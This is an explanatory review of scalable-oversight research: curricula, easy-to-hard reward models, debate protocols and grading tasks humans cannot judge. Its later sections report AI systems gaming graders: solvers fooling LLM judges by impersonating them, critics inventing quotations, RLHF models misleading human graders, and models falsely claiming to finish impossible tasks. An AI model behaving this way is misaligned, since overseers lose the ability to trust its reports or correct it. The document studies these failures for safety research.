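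The variance argument explains much of this. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest GSM8K problems, its attempts at a problem earned different rewards in 34% of updates, compared with 4% for the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker on GSM8K before training, and its attempts earned different rewards in 21% of updates even on the easiest problems. Its gains ranged only from 36.5 points with the easiest problems to 40.3 with the hardest, so choosing hard problems matters most for a model that has already mastered many of the easier ones.

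In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and, separately, on only the 343 to 409 that each model had solved less than a quarter of the time. Accuracy was 84% to 92% with the smaller sets and 77% to 85% with the full set. Training lasted 1,000 steps with one problem per step, so the easy problems in the full set took up steps that could have gone to repeating the hard ones.

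"Hardest" here means hardest for the model. People can label GSM8K's school problems cheaply and reliably. The model could probably solve many of the hardest ones occasionally, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will still fail all five test attempts 59% of the time. The results therefore favour reliable labels on problems the model often gets wrong, but they don't show that overseers should label work that people find hard to judge.

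The selection method also has a practical flaw, because the researchers needed the answer to every problem to find the hardest tenth, and the overseer is trying to avoid paying for all those answers. An overseer could instead look for problems where the model's answers vary between attempts, but this would miss those where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

The size of the gains may not carry over to other tasks. A model that gains 39 points must have started at 61% or lower, which is surprisingly low for Qwen3-14B on grade-school mathematics. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish and format its answers. On the much harder AIME, only the Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest problems improved, from 33.3% to 40.0% with eight attempts per question, a difference of one question out of 15.

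### Hard problems that are still within reach

Other experiments favour intermediate difficulty. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) selected Countdown puzzles during training by the model's predicted success rate. Aiming for 50% worked better than 30% or 70%. The 30% target brought in too many unsolvable puzzles, while the 70% target filled the batches with puzzles the model always solved. For programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that medium problems offer the best balance between learning speed and generalisation.

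These results and those of Pikus and colleagues may describe much the same problems, since one researcher can label "hard" what another labels "medium". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. Adding harder problems almost always helped if the model occasionally solved them, but problems that it persistently failed gave erratic results. In *POPE*, after long training on very hard problems, the model earned some reward on only about 6% of them, and changing the training objective to encourage exploration did not make them solvable.

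Occasional success doesn't guarantee fast learning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that a model sometimes solved during training but still solved less than 10% of the time at the end. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* re-examined these problems with a small Qwen model and found that the model improved on them at about a third of the rate it did on other hard problems. This was only partly because they produced usable updates less often. Over a fifth of them produced at least as many usable updates as the average for the hard problems it learned faster, and the model still improved slowly on them.

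An overseer should also be careful about giving up on a problem. Of 218 hard problems on which the model earned no reward in at least one training run, it solved 116 when it later had 128 attempts at each.

Training only on hard problems also has a drawback. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that it increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, but that the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones. Training only on easy problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

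### Easy problems first

An overseer who can label several levels of difficulty also has to decide what order to use them in. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave that name to training that starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time on an easier set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. This network saw more distinct images than one trained only on the harder set, but a network trained on both sets mixed together still did worse.

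Another experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows how easily difficulty is confused with noise. They trained a simple classifier on 50 points from two overlapping groups. Leaving out points on the wrong side of the ideal dividing line reduced the classifier's error from 17.1% to 16.3%. They call the remaining points easier, but to the classifier, the excluded points were indistinguishable from mislabeled ones.

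In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of examples matters. They put examples in easy-first, hard-first or random order and tried up to 180 schedules for enlarging the training set. With clean labels and a normal amount of training, no order reliably beat ordinary training on the full dataset from the start. Easy-first order helped when they cut training to a tenth of its usual length or less. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) similarly finds that, in a simple mathematical model, a curriculum speeds up learning but hardly changes final performance.

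Easy-first training also helped, by a large margin, when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But with 20% and 60% scrambled, the best schedules never used the noisy data. Wu and colleagues scored an example as hard if models trained on other examples usually failed to predict its label. A photograph of a cat labelled as a truck would score as extremely hard, so the curriculum mainly filtered out wrong labels. It would be much less useful against systematic errors, because models can learn to predict those.

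### Curricula in reinforcement learning

The case for including easy problems is stronger in reinforcement learning, because a model that never succeeds learns nothing. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model maps with ten branches of ten points each, leading from one centre. The model had to list the route from the centre to the end of a given branch. It never succeeded, either before or after training with any of four reinforcement learning methods, three of which were meant to help when rewards are rare.

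When half of the training maps had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard maps with no change to the algorithm. Much easier maps didn't help. With two-branch maps in the mixture, for example, the model learned to explore two branches before answering. But a mixture of all the available sizes worked, so the researchers didn't have to know the right difficulty in advance.

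The hard maps still had correct rewards, which an overseer may be unable to provide. Prakash and Buvanesh also trained a model on the five-branch maps alone. It solved around 65% of the hard maps, compared with around 85% for a model trained on both and zero for a model trained only on hard maps. This transfer is more encouraging than the mathematics result in *POPE*, probably because every map requires the same search procedure.

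It is less clear that the order matters once the mixture is right. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared five orderings with the same number of updates, using artificial arithmetic and logic problems. For one type of arithmetic problem, they trained models on solutions of one to five steps and tested them on longer ones. These are two models' accuracies on problems with at least 11 steps:

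| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |

Reinforcement learning on easy problems helped a great deal, but sorting problems by difficulty made almost no difference. The other orderings gave similar results. So did supervised fine-tuning, though it sometimes left models worse at hard problems than before. Both models in the table could solve some problems at every training level from the start, so they didn't need easy problems to get their first rewards. Mordig and colleagues compared final accuracy, so a curriculum might still have saved time.

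Other comparisons disagree about the best order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results on hard tasks from a schedule that phases out the easiest ones early. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training from easy to hard helped more on hard problems and the reverse order helped more on easy ones, but a uniform mixture did better overall than either. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* found uniform mixing suboptimal and got its most balanced results by going from hard to easy. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) concludes that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. Without evidence about its own task, an overseer has little reason to use an elaborate schedule.

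A curriculum can help a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but the number varies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the training problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. One round of training reduced this count from 113 to 41 out of 1,948 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but three rounds reduced it only from 61 to 51 for the base model.

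### Labels from the model itself

All of these curricula need a correct label or reward for every training problem. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues used correct labels only at the start. They trained a model on easy problems with known answers, had it answer slightly harder ones, and trained it further on its own answers. They then repeated this with harder problems.

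Their simplest arithmetic task was addition with the digits written in reverse order, which lets the model work from the units upwards. A 14-million-parameter model first trained on two million correct sums with up to 16 digits. Each later round added 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, labelled with the model's own answers. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

The same process failed on harder tasks. With digits in the normal order, accuracy fell sharply after a few rounds. In multiplication, a model that started with numbers of up to five digits solved only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds.

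Lee and colleagues call this failure an error avalanche. Wrong answers at one level become training data for the next, so the model makes more mistakes at each level. If each level lost 2% of the previous level's accuracy, only 36% of the original accuracy would remain after 50 levels. The model also memorised its mistakes, so further rounds made it less likely to correct them.

The model still worked when the researchers deliberately added some wrong answers, but it failed abruptly once there were too many. It could withstand more of them after 20 rounds than after five. Wrong answers that resembled the model's own mistakes, such as missing digits, did more harm than random numbers of the right length.

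Two filters prevented the collapse without using any correct answers. The first discards unusually short answers, because wrong answers were often missing digits or steps. It kept accuracy in normal addition above 98% up to 70 digits. The second keeps an answer only if at least four of five models, trained from different random starting points, agree on it. For five-digit by six-digit multiplication, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this vote were correct.

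The vote works because there are many ways to get a long multiplication wrong, so models that err independently seldom give the same wrong answer. In 6.7% of the retained answers, at least four models had made the same mistake. With both filters, the models learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. On mazes, voting did about as well as a program that checked the routes.

### Whether labelling the first level is enough

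In these experiments, the overseer labelled only the easiest problems. But arithmetic is unusually well suited to this, because a program can generate any number of problems that are exactly one digit longer. Nobody can produce research problems that way, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is hard to define even in ordinary mathematics. The method also requires the model to solve some problems at the next level. It failed on multiplication without written intermediate steps because the model generalised too poorly.

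The filters may also be less effective for research proofs. A proof has no expected length, and language models that learned from the same textbooks and papers probably share many errors. The vote would keep these shared errors, and each round would reinforce them.

The mathematicians would therefore have to check some of the model's labels above the first level. If 10% of the labels at some level are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one wrong label. That is enough to warn of an avalanche at levels where the mathematicians can grade reliably. This check won't work for research proofs, because graders who are wrong 22% of the time would dispute about four labels in 20 even if every label were correct.

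## Improving the judgment of hard tasks

The mathematicians can't grade research proofs reliably enough to check a model's labels, so they need a better way to grade them. They could train a reward model on their reliable grades of textbook proofs, then use it to grade research proofs. Or they could divide each research proof into parts they can judge reliably and derive a grade for the whole. Either way, the model would train on hard tasks while its supervisors judged only easy ones.

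### A reward model trained on easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tests this kind of reward model on MATH. The researchers supplied solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for the two hardest levels, 4 and 5. They trained both a solver and a reward model on the easy levels, starting from Llemma, a mathematical language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The reward model learned to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. They used solutions from PRM800K and MetaMath. People had marked the steps in PRM800K, and an automatic method had marked those in MetaMath.

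The simplest way to use the reward model is re-ranking, which leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, and the reward model helps choose among their answers. In weighted voting, each solution's vote for its answer is weighted by its score from the reward model. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.5 to 0.6.

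With 1,024 solutions per problem, re-ranking brought the 34-billion-parameter solver to 52.5% on MATH-500. A majority vote over 256 solutions gave 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. Re-ranking's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard levels than on the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also improved the 34-billion-parameter solver's results, which is encouraging for overseers weaker than the model they supervise.

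Re-ranking also helped with programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each harder problem. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems this way, compared with 6.0% when it wrote a single program. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the reward model often chose an incorrect program when a correct one was available.

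The researchers then used the mathematical reward model for reinforcement learning. It graded the 7-billion-parameter solver's attempts at all five levels, and correct answers provided a further reward on levels 1 to 3. These are the solver's accuracies on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Reward used in training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
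| No reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Correct answers, levels 1–3 | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Correct answers, all levels | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| Reward model, all levels | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The reward model had learned only from easy problems, but training with it produced a better solver, even on hard problems, than training with correct answers to problems of every level.

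The gains on hard problems were small, however. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems. With PRM800K, the solver could do 48 more problems after training with the reward model, but only seven of them were hard (a rise from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard problems). With MetaMath, it could do 26 more, of which three were hard (a rise from 14.9% to 16.0%). The hard training questions may not have contributed much either, since a different training method that used only easy questions also reached 16.0% on the hard problems with MetaMath.

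The comparison with correct answers also changes two things at once, because the reward model scores every step, while stored answers are used to check only the last line. Scoring the reasoning can help even when the answers are known. In *PRIME* (2026), rewarding sound reasoning as well as the right answer raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 21.0% to 29.6%. A better test of training on easy problems would compare a step-scoring reward model trained on them with one trained on hard problems.

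More recent evidence suggests that a better grader can reverse the choice between easy and hard data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates mathematics problems whose answers are easy to verify from those whose answers are hard to verify. Rule-based programs often fail when an answer is a complicated mathematical expression. These are the scores after reinforcement learning on each type:

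| Grader | Easy-to-verify problems | Hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| Program comparing answers | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Language model | 41.2 | 43.4 |

The easy-to-verify problems were better training data when the program graded the answers, because their rewards were more accurate. When the language model graded instead, the hard-to-verify problems were better, even though the model didn't see the stored answers. But a person may easily check an answer that a program can't grade reliably, so this is only indirect evidence about work that people struggle to grade.

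### Why checking may carry over better than solving

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* concludes that reward models carry over to hard problems better than solvers do. Its main evidence is that re-ranking helped more on hard problems. But hard problems also leave more room for improvement, and the paper judges the reward models mainly by their effect on re-ranking, not by how accurately they marked the steps. The solvers' transfer gap was also tiny. After supervised fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3, a solver solved only one or two fewer of the 262 hard problems than one fine-tuned on levels 4 and 5.

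There are still good reasons to expect checking to carry over to harder problems. To check a solution, a model only has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before, without finding the steps itself. Many problems are hard because the chain of steps is long or difficult to find, even though each step is ordinary algebra. A reward model that has learned to spot a wrongly expanded bracket at level 2 can probably spot one at level 5. Even reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right seem to have learned to check steps, because their predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the correctness of the answers.

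*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model can learn to verify solutions without learning to produce them. One of its experiments uses Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by following it, but finding one may require an enormous search.

This reasoning is less convincing when a single step is hard to judge, or when a solution leaves out what matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to scientific problems that reach the answer by a shortcut. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a step checker detects these solutions poorly. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged had taken a shortcut. The AI judges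 in that study also missed more shortcuts on problems beyond their ability. A reward model trained on textbook proofs could have similar trouble with a research proof that skips its hardest step, since textbook exercises seldom have a step that hard.

### Optimizing against the reward model

Reinforcement learning can train the solver to write solutions that the reward model wrongly accepts, whereas re-ranking only chooses among solutions the solver has already written. Re-ranking is still slightly vulnerable to the reward model's mistakes. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, choosing the highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting, possibly because one mistakenly high score is enough to get a wrong solution chosen.

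In one reinforcement learning run, the researchers trained on pairs of better and worse solutions from all five levels. The solver's accuracy fell from 14.9% to 10.7% on the hard levels and rose from 44.1% to 49.6% on the easy levels. The reward model was probably not the only cause of the fall, because accuracy on hard problems also dropped, to 12.2%, when they added correct answers for the hard levels. In every run, they decided when to stop by measuring accuracy on 500 further problems from all levels, which an overseer without answers to the hard problems can't do.

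Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with other language models as judges. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and they did not change during training. These are the results for a solver with half a billion parameters after 150 updates, with three judges from the same model family:

| Judge's parameters | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
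|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The smallest judge eventually accepted everything, and the solver lost most of its accuracy. Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, the judges that were initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones generally accepted wrong solutions less often, but none clearly improved a solver. Correct answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver by 5.4 points but didn't detectably help the smaller solver. Many of the accepted mistakes looked ordinary. In one solution, every line was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

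The way the score is calculated can create further loopholes. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models rewarded for the share of steps judged correct learned to put the whole solution into one step, which earned a perfect score of one out of one. But the method could also work well. One solver reached 22.7% on the 2025 AIME with a reward model trained without correct answers, compared with 15.8% for the same solver trained on correct answers.

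The mathematicians could therefore quite safely use a reward model trained on textbook grades to choose among a few research proofs. If they also used it for a long run of reinforcement learning, they would need to keep checking some of the proofs it passed.

### Dividing a hard judgment into parts

In 2018, researchers made three influential proposals for dividing hard judgments, all of which use AI systems to help the judge. Suppose an AI has written a research proof with 20 lemmas, and a mathematician must decide whether to accept it.

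In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, the mathematician asks copies of the current model whether each lemma is right and whether the lemmas together imply the theorem. She combines their answers into a verdict, and the model is trained to give that verdict directly. In the next round, each copy can assess a proof of this size, so with their help she can judge a theory built from 20 such proofs.

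In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, the mathematician first trains assistants to help her evaluate proofs. One might check whether a cited theorem applies, and another might look for counterexamples. She can grade these jobs more easily than a whole proof, so her grades can train a reward model for each assistant. She then uses the assistants' reports to grade research proofs, and those grades train the reward model for the AI that writes the proofs.

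In debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, one AI defends the proof and another attacks it. If the critic disputes lemma 7, the defender breaks its argument for the lemma into smaller steps, and the critic might then dispute a single inequality. The mathematician checks only that inequality, and both AIs train on her decision about who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for a large change to a program. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to look up which version of a software library is in use.

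All three methods use the parts of a task to grade the whole, whereas He and colleagues trained a model on solutions to the parts. Debate needs the fewest human judgments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate a judge has to read and finds that even complex questions can require very few human judgments.

### How mistakes in the parts add up

Suppose the mathematician judges each of the 20 lemmas correctly 98% of the time, her errors are independent, and any one mistake makes her verdict on the proof wrong. Her verdict then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of being right. She would do better to judge the whole proof directly if she could get that right 70% of the time. To reach 90% by judging the lemmas, she would have to be right about each one 99.5% of the time.

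For a pass/fail grade, though, the 67% applies only to sound proofs. She fails a sound proof if she wrongly rejects any of its lemmas, which happens 33% of the time. She passes a proof with one false lemma only if she misses that lemma and accepts the other 19, which happens 1.4% of the time (0.02 × 0.98¹⁹). If she instead judged whole proofs directly and was wrong 30% of the time on sound and unsound proofs alike, she would pass 30% of the unsound ones. In reinforcement learning, wrongly passing an attempt is usually more harmful than wrongly failing one, so judging the lemmas could give a better training signal even though she would pass only 67% of sound proofs. But this assumes that she misses false lemmas at random, and she may pass a false lemma every time if it fits a misconception she holds.

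She can reduce random errors by repeating the judgments. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

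$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

They completed the puzzle without error. For the mathematician, p is 0.98, so requiring a lead of two votes would make each verdict on a lemma 99.96% reliable. All 20 verdicts would then be right 99.2% of the time, and reaching them would take about 42 judgments instead of 20.

The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step and the votes are independent. Both conditions can fail. *LEAD* (2026) reports that in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, models were nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, which no number of votes could fix. The hard steps often differed between models, so mixing models in the vote may help.

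Judges from different models still share many mistakes, however. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. In juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

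After a task is divided, someone also has to combine the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared several ways of dividing a decision about sales tax among AI agents. The two broadest divisions produced 49 and 56 wrong decisions, two intermediate ones produced 34 each, and the finest produced 46. Of those 46 errors, 39 first appeared in the final step, where an agent combined the earlier results. In a mathematical proof, the equivalent step is deciding whether the lemmas together imply the theorem.

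### Flaws that nobody can locate

In a debate, the mathematician doesn't have to judge all 20 lemmas, but the critic has to know which one to dispute. Debate can fail here because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes (2020) described and a commenter on Shlegeris's post raised. A dishonest defender can divide a false claim into parts so that both AIs know one part must be false, but neither can tell which. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this happened in early experiments without anyone planning it.

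In their example, a defender claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The defender divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both AIs can quickly tell from a standard test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding the false one amounts to factoring the number, and no publicly known method does this efficiently. The critic will almost certainly dispute a range where the claim is true, and lose.

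Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, or prover, divides its claim into parts as before. The critic, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a question a person can judge. The prover is rewarded for identifying errors in the estimates, and the reward is greater for larger errors.

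Suppose one of 20 parts is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each part a 95% chance of being true. This is only five percentage points too low for the 19 true parts. It is badly wrong for the false part, but the prover can't tell which part that is. Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover very little. If all 20 parts are true and the prover can show this, any estimate that is too low gives it a chance to earn a reward.

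Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can defend itself in this way with not much more computing power than the prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts. To show that training makes the prover answer nearly all questions correctly, they also assume that an honest prover knows the answer to every part it puts forward and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if no part's probability changes by more than ε, the conclusion's probability changes by at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. The paper's original definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this.

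A claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. A proof with 20 necessary lemmas is much less stable, because one false lemma invalidates it, and ρ is 20. Prover-estimator debate may reject a correct proof like this. The authors accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish an unstable but correct argument from an unstable false one.

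Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* how much checking is needed when an argument is unstable. In their version of debate, the critic can object that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, favoring parts on which the conclusion depends heavily. If the defender's claim is false, the chosen part is also false with probability at least 1/ρ.

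Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim rests on 99 others and ρ is 4. The bottom level has 970,299 claims, but each run of the debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so about 192 runs would catch it 95% of the time. If every claim needed all 99 of its supporting claims, as in a proof, ρ would be 99 and using the critic would take no less work than checking every claim. Li and colleagues prove that no other method that relies only on human judgments can do substantially better.

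The mathematicians could make some arguments more stable by asking for redundant support. A theorem with three independent proofs is still proven if one of them fails. But finding even one proof may be the hard part, so this will often be impractical.

Both protocols also assume that the person's final judgment is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption in a simpler setting, where one AI answers a person's questions. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. An overseer would have to estimate both rates for the task at hand.

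### What debate has added in experiments

In earlier experiments, debate helped mainly when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could. Recent studies have tested it on questions where the debaters have no such advantage.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it partly reflects the low starting point, because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The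 percentages suggest there were 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In the study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with or without a critic. For three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points with the main prompts. It made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong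 ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, and one critique worked as well as several rounds of argument. These conditions are still a hypothesis, because the study tested only five pairs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in reinforcement learning by training a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewards based on correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed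 about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

The stability is probably more valuable than the two extra points, because an overseer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Stability may matter even more for research tasks without clear answers, but the judge in this experiment only had to decide whether a final answer was right.

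The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the debates balanced in competition mathematics, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle gap in a research proof. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable.

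## Tasks that no human can grade

The researchers who tested debate could tell whether it helped because they knew the right answers. For some tasks, nobody knows the right answers to even a small test set. Enough mathematicians with enough time could probably decide whether a research proof is right, but they could not do so for a proof built on concepts that only an AI system understands. Safety researchers may be in a similar position when they judge whether a new model is safe to release.

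### What an overseer can still measure

Without correct labels for hard tasks, an overseer can't train the comparison model or score either model, and so can't measure the transfer gap. The overseer also can't tell when to stop training or which of several methods worked best.

Overseers can still measure how often graders agree and whether a model contradicts itself. But graders may agree because they share a mistake, and a model can be consistently wrong.

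The errors that remain on such tasks are likely to be systematic. If graders erred at random and were right more often than not, a large enough vote would reveal the right answer, and people could grade the task. So when no number of people can grade a task, they must either be guessing or be making largely the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory exposed the error, which polling more physicists would not have done. Safety research may not get that kind of correction in time, because the decisive experiment could be the release of a dangerous model.

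### Models that learned to mislead their graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that look right. The models had about seven billion parameters and are long out of date, but few experiments have measured the effect on human graders so directly.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks, because people without a time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with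 an average of 34 tests each.

They trained one reading model with a reward model based on human judgments of the same task, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. These are the results before and after training:

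| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, the approval rate and the grading error rate rose by almost the same amount, so if accuracy stayed constant, nearly all the new errors were wrong programs that the students passed.

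Students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so the graders weren't being lazy. The reading models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so students had to rely more on their tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

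Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

An overseer without an answer key could easily mistake more convincing wrong answers for progress. Suppose graders pass 90% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, and 40% of a model's programs are right. Graders approve 54% of its programs. If training leaves accuracy at 40% but raises the pass rate for wrong programs to 48%, approval rises to 65%. An overseer who assumed the graders were as reliable as before would conclude that accuracy had risen to 58%.

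The time limits made these tasks harder than they needed to be, and the programming reward was easy to exploit. With more time, the graders could presumably have caught many of the errors, but extra time doesn't help with a task that people can't grade at all.

Later models still misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests published in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Researchers can catch these lies because any claim to have finished an impossible task is false, but they can't use this check when a task might be possible.

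Detecting deception from a model's internal activations may not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model.

### What easy tasks teach, and what they leave open

The mathematicians catch nearly every bluff in a textbook proof, so training on their textbook grades rewards sound arguments. They sometimes pass a bluff in a research proof, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to bluff again. If a model can learn a general habit of honesty from textbook proofs, that habit may carry over to research, but training on bad research grades could undo it.

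A version of this argument appears in *evhub's shortform*, a LessWrong thread kept by Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. One commenter objected that a method for training models without labels was research into making AI more capable, not safer. A reply argued that it should count as safety research.

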